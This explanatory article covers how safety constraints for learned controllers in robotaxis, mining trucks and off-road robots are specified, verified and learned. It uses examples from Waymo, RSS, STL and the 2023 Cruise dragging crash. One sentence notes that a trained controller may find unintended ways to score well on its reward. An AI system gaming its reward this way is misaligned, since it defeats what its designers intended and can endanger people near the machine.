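# Specifying and verifying learned safety constraints for autonomous ground vehicles and robots

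## Learned controllers and the safety constraints placed on them

Autonomous ground vehicles are machines that move over land and steer themselves, such as robotaxis, mining trucks, farm tractors and delivery robots. Many use a learned controller, which is software that chooses steering, speed or joint commands with a model trained on data. Engineers require the controller to satisfy safety constraints, which are conditions on the machine's states or actions that must hold at all times, whatever the task. For example, the machine must not hit a person, tip over or enter a ditch. In some systems the constraint is also learned from data, because nobody can specify in advance, for example, which patches of mud will hold a given truck.

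Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 89% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The service operated in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, the cars completed 1,528,823 rides that month, according to regulator data presented in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nobody sits at the wheel, but remote staff helped the California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.

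### The parts of a learned driving system

Many times a second, a self-driving machine senses, estimates where it is and what surrounds it, picks a path and moves its actuators. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes this whole loop on a one-fifth-scale truck that weighs 11 to 13 kg and drives over trails, dirt and roots at 6 to 10 m/s with all its computing on board.

The truck carries a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), a depth camera, an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, and a satellite receiver. Software compares successive lidar scans and adds the inertial readings to estimate the truck's position and orientation at about 200 Hz. A mapping module builds a grid of ground heights at 10 Hz. A vision model labels the camera image at 24 Hz to estimate traversability, meaning how safely this truck can cross a patch of ground.

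The planner then generates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle. It rolls each one forward for 2 seconds in steps of 0.02 seconds, using a dynamics model, which is a formula or network that predicts how the truck will respond. That makes 60,000 predictions per cycle, and with a simple dynamics model the planner runs 50 cycles a second. It scores the predicted paths against the map and sends a command to the steering and the motor. Two protections involve no learning: the onboard computer clips commands to safe ranges, and separate hardware cuts motor power when the radio link drops.

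Some robots plan with a world model instead of an explicit map. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot's sensors will show after an action. It makes this prediction in a compressed internal representation called the latent.

A self-driving city car has the same chain of components, but the learned ones are larger. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their properties. A vision-language model adds information about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those trajectories.

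### Where learning enters

Perception is the most familiar place for a learned component to introduce a safety error. If the vision model labels wet grass as gravel, every later stage relies on that label, and the vehicle will brake too late even if the planner is flawless.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) examined 641 papers on road driving, selected from 13,583 search results, and found that learned methods mostly handle upper-level decisions, such as which path or manoeuvre to take, while conventional methods work underneath as a safety layer. Waymo's learned model does more, because it generates the trajectory itself. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent, "AI-based" layer that tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Even if the limits are hard, the software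 that decides whether a path violates them is still partly learned, so it needs checking too.

Waymo presents this layer as the answer to pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns pixels into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a physical machine has no reload button. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that build end-to-end systems. But the technical argument doesn't depend on Waymo's word, since Hu and colleagues also find that the opacity of such planners makes formal checking and debugging extremely hard.

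The dynamics model can also be learned. Rana and colleagues found that below roughly 4 m/s, a hand-written "bicycle" model, which treats the vehicle as one front and one rear wheel on a frame, tracks as well as a learned one and computes faster. The learned model is more useful at higher speed, when tyres slip and the simple geometry no longer describes the motion. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that earlier learned models typically assume that the terrain stays the same, and that those that infer terrain from images cannot adapt to a surface they have never encountered. Rana and colleagues refit a handful of coefficients from the truck's recent motion while it drives. This helps, but the truck can only collect motion data from a new surface once it is driving on it.

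Finally, the constraint can be learned. *AnyNav* (2025) estimates friction from camera images and converts it into a maximum speed at which the vehicle can turn on that terrain without significant drift. In the simplest friction model, if the tyres can supply a sideways acceleration *a*, the top speed in a turn of radius *r* is √(*a r*). For a turn of 10 m radius, the top speed is 6.3 m/s if the tyres can supply 4 m/s², and 4.5 m/s if they can supply 2 m/s². In AnyNav's own model, friction also varies with how fast the tyre slides. The physics is sound, but the speed limit depends on a friction value that a network estimates from an image.

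### A vehicle, a ditch and two surfaces

In a simple example, a utility vehicle drives towards a ditch at 10 m/s (36 km/h). It can brake at 4 m/s² on gravel but only at 2 m/s² on wet grass, which gives stopping distances of 12.5 m and 25 m. A planner with a 2-second horizon, like AlphaTruck's, covers 20 m at this speed, which is enough to stop on gravel but not on wet grass.

The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the machine at one moment well enough to predict what comes next. In this example, two numbers are enough: the distance to the ditch, say 30 m, and the speed, say 10 m/s. A real vehicle's state also includes its heading, roll angle and other quantities. The controller only has an estimate of the state, and that estimate is out of date because computing takes time. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels another metre every tenth of a second.

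An *action* is what the controller commands, such as full braking. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the vehicle is 29.02 m from the ditch and moving at 9.6 m/s on gravel, or 29.01 m away and moving at 9.8 m/s on wet grass. The vehicle's motion on the two surfaces barely differs at first, so it can be slow to detect that it is on the wrong one.

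A *disturbance* is an influence on the motion that the controller does not choose and cannot know in advance, such as a gust of wind or a dip in the ground. The designer partly decides what counts as a disturbance. One designer might write separate dynamics for gravel and grass. Another might write a single braking rate of 3 m/s² with a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² either way, which covers both surfaces but means treating good gravel as if it might be grass.

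The *operating domain* is the set of conditions (terrain, weather, speed, other people) under which the developer declares the machine safe. One example is "dry gravel, daylight, at most 10 m/s, nobody within 50 m", which excludes wet grass. Operating domains can change over time. Hubbard notes that Waymo removed freeways from its service for more than two months in 2026 and began gradually restoring access at the end of July.

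### Constraints and costs

Most planners look for the path with the lowest cost, a number that adds up things like travel time, jerky steering and rough ground. Training by reinforcement learning works with the same idea under the opposite sign: the learner collects rewards, and penalties count against them. A constraint is a different kind of object, and the standard planning problem keeps the two apart. In the form that Hu and colleagues give, slightly shortened, the planner must

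minimise  J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + J_N(x_N)

subject to  xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ),  xᵢ in free space,  xᵢ and uᵢ within their limits.

Here xᵢ is the state at step i, uᵢ the action, f the dynamics and J the cost. The terms on the first line can be traded off against each other, but the constraints on the second line must all hold. The formula has no term for disturbances, so a plan that satisfies it keeps the vehicle out of the ditch only to the extent that f predicts the vehicle's motion correctly.

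Suppose a planner for the utility vehicle is penalized 1 point per second of travel and 1,000 points for ending up in the ditch. A short cut along the edge saves 30 seconds but carries a 2% chance of sliding in. The planner takes it because the expected penalty of 20 points is less than the 30 points saved. Raising the ditch penalty to 10,000 points rules out this short cut but still allows one that saves the same time with a 0.2% chance of sliding in. The planner can still accept a higher risk of the ditch if it saves enough time. Under a constraint such as "the chance of entering the ditch stays below one in a million", it must reject any route that exceeds the limit, however much time the route saves.

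Costs suit preferences that vary between missions. A user may prefer a dirt trail to grass for a routine inspection but accept grass for a shorter route on an urgent mission, and Rana and colleagues describe methods that let the user supply that preference at deployment. Avoiding ditches should be a constraint that users cannot override. Unlike costs, however, constraints can be impossible to satisfy. When the vehicle is already too close to a hazard to stop, a cost still lets the planner rank the bad options, while a constraint alone leaves it with no solution.

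Controllers are usually trained with rewards or examples of good driving, but neither guarantees that the controller will respect a constraint. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) identify two ways training can fail. The learner may find a way to score well that its designers never intended, or it may fit its training examples too closely and perform badly in other situations. Penalizing collisions heavily during training makes them rarer, but it does not make avoiding them a constraint.

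### Verification, validation, certification and assurance

Engineers use four words for the work of showing that a constraint holds, and everyday speech blurs them.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. An engineer who proves that the utility vehicle always stops before the ditch, given 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², has verified it. The strict version is a proof that covers every behaviour the model allows. A weaker relative, falsification, searches for a case in which the system fails; finding one settles the matter, and finding none proves nothing. (Manganaris and colleagues file falsification under "validation", a looser use of that word.)

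*Validation* means checking that the specification and the system are adequate for real use. The same engineer takes the vehicle out after rain, measures 2 m/s² and learns that the specification assumed the wrong ground conditions, even though the proof contained no mistake.

*Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised body that stated requirements are met, as when an inspectorate certifies that a vehicle's brakes reach a required performance. It differs from an operating permit, which authorises a service. For example, California's utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion, which covers 18 counties, in mid-August 2026.

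*Assurance* is justified confidence that the system is safe enough. The term also covers the work of building that confidence from proofs, tests, operating records and an account of how they fit together. For example, the developer of the utility vehicle would provide assurance by using the braking proof, the wet-grass measurements and a rule against driving after rain to argue that the vehicle may work near ditches. Waymo distinguishes assurance from its crash record. The company reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries where its benchmark predicts 58 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but they rest on crash reports that federal rules require and that outsiders can download. Because a crash rate becomes available only after the cars have driven, Waymo calls the figures "retrospective validation" and judges readiness through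 its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

### Why fields, forests, mines and farms are harder

Waymo's cars have painted lanes, detailed maps and a traffic code. Waymo's checking layer tests trajectories against that code, so part of the specification already existed. Nearly all of this is missing off the road, so planners have to work from free space and terrain shape instead. *UnsDrive* (2026) describes most existing systems as vulnerable to noisy perception and to errors that build up over a long plan.

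Sensors also cannot directly measure the ground properties that matter most. Friction is "not directly measurable", so AnyNav had no true values to compare its estimates with and tested them indirectly, by how well they predicted the vehicle's motion. Simulation cannot easily make up for this. Rana and colleagues still test on the real truck because the parameters of tyres, suspension and soil are hard to measure and vary from site to site, so the vehicle "brakes or turns differently than predicted".

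Height alone does not distinguish a tuft of tall grass from a rock. A robot that stops for everything of that height cannot cross a meadow, but if it drives through everything, it will eventually hit a rock. The grass may also hide a ditch. Even a correctly identified object can be an obstacle for one vehicle and not for another. AlphaTruck has 107 mm of clearance under its chassis and a common tenth-scale research car has 30 mm, so a root 60 mm high blocks the car but not the truck. Because the constraint depends on the vehicle as well as the terrain, a new vehicle needs a new constraint.

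Large off-road machines already work without drivers. Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) reports that 78 converted haul trucks at the Roy Hill iron mine in Australia had driven more than 7 million km autonomously by January 2026. By November they had moved over 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). The supplier CiDi reports shipping more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). These figures count all autonomous trucks, regardless of how much of their software is learned or hand-written. Mine operators can also make driving safer by grading the haul roads and keeping strangers out, which narrows the operating domain in a way that isn't possible in a forest.

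To interpret a developer's claim that the utility vehicle "will not enter the ditch", a reader needs to know whether the guarantee covers every run or 99 runs in 100. The reader also needs to know whether the underlying model assumes braking at 4 m/s² or allows for anything down to 2 m/s², and what evidence shows that the model matches the vehicle in the field. Small changes can end that match. On AlphaTruck, hot weather slowed the graphics processor enough to cause navigation failures. A braking proof that assumes 50 new commands a second would still have been valid on such a day, but it would no longer have described the truck.

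## How a safety constraint is written down

To verify that a vehicle "will not enter the ditch", an engineer must first write that requirement as a condition on numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from the ditch. There are several ways to do this, and they don't all rule out the same behavior. For example, a condition on the vehicle's current position alone allows it to approach the ditch too fast to stop in time.

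### States in which the harm has happened

The simplest specification is a *failure set*, the set of states in which the harm has already happened. For the utility vehicle, let p be the distance in metres from its front wheels to the edge of the ditch, and v its speed. The failure set contains every state with p ≤ 0, whatever the value of v. Engineers usually describe the set with a function h(s) of the state s that is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. Here h(s) = p. In a forest, h(s) could be the gap between the vehicle's body and the nearest trunk.

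A failure set is easy to agree on and check. It doesn't depend on the brakes or the weather, because neither changes where the ditch is. But it gives no warning when failure has become unavoidable. A vehicle 5 m from the ditch and moving toward it at 10 m/s is outside the failure set, and even with full braking on gravel, it will be inside about half a second later.

### States from which the harm is unavoidable

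The *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure under given dynamics, including the failure set itself.

For the ditch, a short derivation gives the tube. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a needs v/a seconds to stop. Its speed falls steadily from v to zero, so it averages v/2, and the distance it covers is

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/(2a).

If braking is the only way to avoid the ditch, the tube consists of all states in which p is no greater than the stopping distance, v²/(2a). At 10 m/s, the utility vehicle's stopping distance is 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m on gravel and 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m on wet grass, so a vehicle 20 m from the ditch is outside the tube on gravel and inside it on wet grass. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed to 20 m/s quadruples the two distances to 50 m and 100 m.

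A *safety value function* V(s) turns the tube into a graded measure by giving the smallest value h will reach if the vehicle starts in state s and the controller acts as well as it can. For the ditch, V(s) = p − v²/(2a). At 30 m and 10 m/s, V is 17.5 m on gravel and 5 m on wet grass. At 20 m and the same speed, V is 7.5 m on gravel and −5 m on wet grass, so on wet grass the vehicle needs 5 m more to stop than it has.

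These figures assume that the engineer knows the surface. The alternative is the single braking rate of 3 m/s² with a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² either way. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats this as a game against an imaginary opponent. The controller chooses the braking to keep the vehicle out of the failure set, and the opponent chooses the disturbance, at every instant, to push it in. A state is safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the vehicle out whatever the opponent does. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the equation for the outcome of this game. With u for the action, w for the disturbance and f for the dynamics, it is

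min { h(s) − V(s,t),  ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(s,u,w,t) } = 0,  with V(s,0) = h(s).

Time runs backwards from zero, so V(s,−2) is the result of a game that lasts two seconds. The equation requires both terms in the braces to be at least zero and one of them to equal zero. The first term keeps V from exceeding h, because the worst moment of a drive cannot be better than the present one. In the second term, ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. The controller picks u to make that rate as large as possible, and the opponent picks w to make it as small as possible. While the worst moment is still ahead, the second term must be zero. In a game without a time limit, ∂V/∂t is also zero, so V stays constant along the path if both sides play perfectly.

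We can check the equation with the ditch example. The opponent's best choice is always to reduce braking by 1 m/s², which leaves 2 m/s², so the solution should be V = p − v²/4. The distance shrinks at rate v, which lowers V at rate v. Braking reduces the speed at 2 m/s², which raises V at rate (v/2) × 2 = v. The two changes cancel, as the equation requires.

The length of the game matters for the same reason a planner's horizon does. A vehicle that needs five seconds to stop on wet grass covers only 16 m in the first two seconds of braking, so a two-second calculation wrongly marks it as safe when it is 20 m from an obstacle.

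Qadri and colleagues prove that, over unlimited time, the same controllers are best at avoiding the failure set and the tube, because a vehicle that enters the tube must eventually fail. In practice, checking the vehicle's current state against the tube rather than the failure set leaves the software time to act.

Computing the tube is the hard part. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid. With 100 points per quantity, a state made up of distance and speed needs 10,000 grid points, and a state with six quantities needs a trillion. Qadri and colleagues mention neural approximations for larger problems. Control barrier functions are another way to describe a region the vehicle can always stay inside. The guarantee also depends on the bound on the disturbance. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 50 m to stop. If the designer allows for ice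 everywhere, the vehicle will start braking four times as far from the ditch as it needs to on gravel.

### Requirements about timing

A set of forbidden states is an awkward way to express a requirement such as "after detecting a ditch, stop within 4 seconds". *Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its smallest formulas compare one quantity with a threshold, as in "distance ≥ 1 m". As Manganaris and colleagues set out, engineers combine these with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with three operators that refer to a time window from a to b:

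- □[a,b] φ ("always"): φ holds at every moment in the window.
- ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some moment in the window.
- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some moment in the window, and φ holds until then.

A formula is true or false for a given drive, and it also has a *robustness*, the signed margin by which the drive satisfies or violates it. For "distance ≥ 1 m" at one moment, the robustness is the distance minus 1 m. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

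The rule "always, for 10 seconds, stay at least 1 m away from the tree" is written □[0,10] (distance ≥ 1 m). The robustness is 0.4 m if the vehicle's closest approach during those 10 seconds is 1.4 m, and −0.3 m if it is 0.7 m.

The "eventually" formula ◇[0,4] (speed ≤ 0.5 m/s) requires the vehicle to slow to 0.5 m/s or less within 4 seconds, with the clock starting when it begins to brake from 10 m/s. On gravel it stops after 2.5 seconds, so the robustness is 0.5 m/s. On wet grass it is still moving at 2 m/s after 4 seconds, so the robustness is −1.5 m/s. A vehicle that comes to rest in the ditch within 4 seconds also satisfies the formula, so the engineer has to add "and always p > 0". The combined robustness is then the smaller of a speed and a distance, which means little until someone decides how many metres are equivalent to 1 m/s.

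STL is useful for learned controllers because an evaluator can apply it to recorded drives without seeing inside the network. Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SAFE-SMART* on an agent that had learned to drive in the video game *Mario Kart*. They recorded 100 runs, scored them against three STL rules, changed the agent's rewards in response and recorded another 100. The share of runs that obeyed the speed limit rose from 30% to 83%, and the share that finished a lap in time rose from 86% to 100%. Compliance with the rule about staying on the track rose from 8% to 99%. However, the worst run matters more than the average for a safety constraint, and the worst violation of this rule was as bad as before, with a robustness of −19 both times.

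The track rule also shows that a precise formula can permit the behavior it was meant to prevent. It requires a car that leaves the track to return within 60 time steps. A car could cut across the dirt for the whole lap and still satisfy the rule by touching the track once every 50 steps.

### Rules about other road users

If the opponent in the Hamilton-Jacobi game could steer every nearby car at will, a robotaxi on a busy motorway would have no safe state, because the cars around it could close in from all sides. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore requires that a car never cause a crash, rather than that it never be in one. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and formalises the legal duty of care in five rules: a car must not hit another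 from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must give right of way even to those who take it wrongly, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. The worst case it allows for is that the car in front brakes as hard as the model permits, while the car behind speeds up during its response time ρ and only then begins to brake. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum gap is

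d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_own) − v_f² / (2 a_lead),

or zero if that is negative. Here a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, a_own is the braking it is sure to achieve and a_lead is the hardest braking the front car might apply. The third and fourth terms are the stopping distance v²/(2a) again, once for each car.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 m before it brakes and 21²/8 = 55.1 m while braking. The front car covers 400/16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is 40.4 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

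| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| Own braking 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Own braking 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Lead braking 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires a "proper response", in which the car accelerates no faster than a_accel during the response time, then brakes at a_own or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car responding this way every time never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this lengthwise rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion.

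Neither proof covers a front car that brakes harder than a_lead. If it brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has allowed for only 8 m/s², the gap is 5 m too short in the worst case, and the rear car hits it at about 6.3 m/s. Setting a_lead very high would prevent this, but cars would then keep gaps too large to be practical in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values.

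Regulators have set few of these assumptions. The engineering association IEEE published a standard on them, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In an overview from that January, IEEE (2022) cites only two regulatory precedents. Germany lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

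IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions a developer must make in a set of common scenarios. When one car follows another, the developer must assume an upper limit on how hard the lead car can brake. For a pedestrian near a crossing, the assumptions include limits on speed and on how quickly the pedestrian can change direction. The limits appear as symbols, such as β_max, and the developer chooses their values. These values should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

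That definition allows a wide range of values. The studies that IEEE collected put average walking speeds at around 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but one list of people crossing illegally has a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the peak speed of the fastest sprinters. A robotaxi that assumed every person on the pavement might move that fast could hardly drive down a city street. IEEE's working group has since published a guide to choosing the values, IEEE 3321-2024. The group excludes perception and prediction errors from the scope of IEEE 2846 and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, so a car can comply with it and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

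*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) sets out NVIDIA's more general principle. Each road user has a "safety procedure", typically to brake firmly and hold a steady course. Its "claimed set" is every place and time it could occupy during that procedure, braking anywhere between the required rate and the hardest possible. Every road user must begin its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before its claimed set overlaps another's. For a car approaching a wall or a ditch, this means braking while it still has room to stop.

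NVIDIA's Safety Force Field differs from RSS mainly in handling steering and braking together. Nistér and colleagues argue that a rule with separate lengthwise and sideways gaps would forbid a car from edging diagonally into a congested lane, which human drivers do all the time. Their method also works without lanes, for example in a yard, where the safety procedure can be to brake while holding the current steering angle. But it still needs an assumed figure for how hard other vehicles can brake, as RSS does, and it leaves each road user to allow for its own reaction time.

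### A pull-over rule that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m (20 feet). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with California's utilities commission.

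A human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, but at 1.83 seconds it began to move again, reaching 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. Her body obstructed the car, one wheel began to turn out of step with the others, and the software responded to this apparent fault by stopping the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

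The second movement followed a safety rule. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is useful because a car stopped in a busy lane can cause another crash. In this case, the lidars that located objects for the collision system detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The rule for a frontal impact was an emergency stop, but after a side impact like this one the car was to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the car drove on to look for a better spot.

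Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed. The designers had allowed for uncertainty in one of the rule's inputs by making the software treat anything it couldn't identify as a possible person, so the software's failure to keep recognising the pedestrian did not affect the choice of manoeuvre. They had made no similar allowance for uncertainty about where the impact was.

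The formal methods described above would not have caught this on their own. Contact with a pedestrian is already in the failure set, and a specification containing only "never touch a pedestrian" doesn't cover what to do afterwards. STL can express Cruise's rule: always, if there is a side impact, eventually stop in the outermost lane. It can also express a better one: always, if the car has stopped after hitting something that may be a person, it stays still until someone clears it to move. A verification tool could check a controller against either formula, but choosing between them is a matter of validation and requires someone to consider that a person could be under the car.

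*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues for something close to the second rule. The car had recent data suggesting that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her, so Koopman thinks it should have waited at least for approval from Cruise's remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman also objects to the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, a "minimal risk condition", because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal.

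It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary says that the collision may have been unavoidable, but Koopman, citing the same report's calculations, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented it. At that moment she was 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead and the car was moving at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). If she is treated as stationary, the stopping distance formula v²/(2a) implies that, to stop before reaching her, the car had to brake at 5.2 m/s² with no delay, 6.9 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, or 10.4 m/s² after 0.4 seconds. The first two rates are plausible on a dry road, and the third is at or beyond the limit for ordinary tyres. Braking immediately would probably have been enough, but a delay of a few tenths of a second could have made the collision unavoidable.

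Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. But by the recall report's estimate, the same flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, that rate would produce between 3 and 27 such collisions, so the operator of a fleet that size has to treat them as foreseeable. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still.

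Correcting a rule like this also depends on people outside the company learning what happened. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff showed regulators a video of the crash the day after it happened, in some meetings over a faulty connection, and did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

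### Constraints that resist formulas

Some constraints are hard to write down even when everyone agrees on their purpose. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. The failure set is simple, consisting of the states in which the vehicle is on its side or roof, but it is hard to describe which terrain would flip the vehicle at which speeds.

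Textbook physics gives a starting point for a rollover constraint. A rigid vehicle standing across a slope tips over when the tangent of the slope angle exceeds half the distance between its left and right wheels divided by the height of its centre of gravity. If the wheels are 1.6 m apart and the loaded vehicle's centre of gravity is 1.2 m high, the limit is about 34°. If the vehicle turns uphill at 10 m/s on a 25 m radius, the sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² has the same effect as another 22° of tilt, so the limit falls to 12°. If the downhill wheels also drop into a 20 cm rut, the tilt increases by about 7° and the limit falls to roughly 4°.

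The formula is correct for a rigid vehicle, but a real vehicle's suspension leans and its load can shift. Grass may hide the rut. Soft soil gives way under the downhill wheels, which carry the most weight. On wet grass, the tyres may slide before the vehicle reaches 4 m/s². Sliding prevents this kind of rollover, but the vehicle can still trip and roll over if its wheels catch on a root. An engineer could set a blanket limit, such as "never cross a slope steeper than 4°", but that would keep the vehicle off most hillsides and still not protect it from a deeper rut.

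"Always keep roll below 30°" is a valid signal temporal logic (STL) formula that onboard sensors can check, but by the time the roll reaches 30°, the vehicle may be unable to avoid rolling over. A more useful constraint is to stay outside the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the vehicle can no longer avoid failure. Computing that set requires the soil strength, hidden shape and friction of ground the vehicle has not yet touched. Experienced drivers steer around dangerous ground without being able to state the rule they follow, so researchers try to infer the constraint from how they drive.

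## Learning constraints from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning infers the constraint an expert obeyed from the expert's safe behaviour. An engineer supplies recorded drives, called demonstrations, and a reward function describing what the driver was trying to achieve, such as arriving quickly. Where the driver passed up reward, a constraint may explain why. For example, if a driver heading for a field 40 m away takes a 300 m detour over a bridge, the direct route probably contains something to avoid.

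### Finding what the expert passed up

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It starts with no constraint and repeats two steps:

1. Train a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) to collect as much reward as possible while obeying the current constraint.
2. Compare the states this policy visits with the states the expert visits, and choose a new constraint that penalizes the policy as heavily as possible relative to the expert.

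In the ditch example, the initial policy drives straight across the ditch. The expert never does, so the algorithm forbids crossing it. The next policy may drive along the edge at full speed, which the expert also never does, so the algorithm extends the constraint to high speeds near the edge. This continues until the policy can no longer gain reward by doing what the expert doesn't.

Let c(s) be the learned constraint, with high values for dangerous states, and let J(π, c) be the total of c over a drive under policy π, averaged over many drives. With K tasks, each with its own reward r_k and expert policy π_k^E, the two-level objective is

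outer: choose c to maximise (1/K) Σ_k [ J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c) ]

inner: for each task k, choose π_k to maximise J(π_k, r_k), subject to J(π_k, c) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. The outer step also averages over the policies from all earlier rounds, so that a new constraint does not readmit an old short cut.

Kim and colleagues solve the inner problem by training the policy on the reward r − λc. They raise the weight λ while the policy violates the constraint and lower it when the total is below the limit. Because the limit applies to the total of c over the whole drive, and c can be negative, many safe moments could in principle offset a dangerous one. This constraint is therefore weaker than one that must hold at all times.

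Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints their algorithm finds yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more than the expert does. The expert need not drive optimally, but the true constraint must be among the algorithm's candidates. They do not prove that the learned constraint equals the true one.

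### One task leaves too many explanations

A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do fits the demonstrations perfectly, but a robot that obeys it can do little except repeat the expert's trip. The driver who took the bridge also never crossed the meadow behind the shed, and nothing in the recording distinguishes the harmless meadow from the ditch. Many training algorithms make this problem worse by rewarding a policy for varied behaviour (its "entropy"). The policy then occasionally visits every reachable state, which pushes the outer step towards forbidding every state the expert skipped.

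Kim and colleagues address this problem by using demonstrations of many tasks in the same environment. Drivers who deliver to ten different fields will eventually cross the meadow, and the algorithm then cannot forbid the meadow without penalizing an expert.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten start-and-goal tasks. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A network trained on a single task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs, by averaging or taking the maximum, also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

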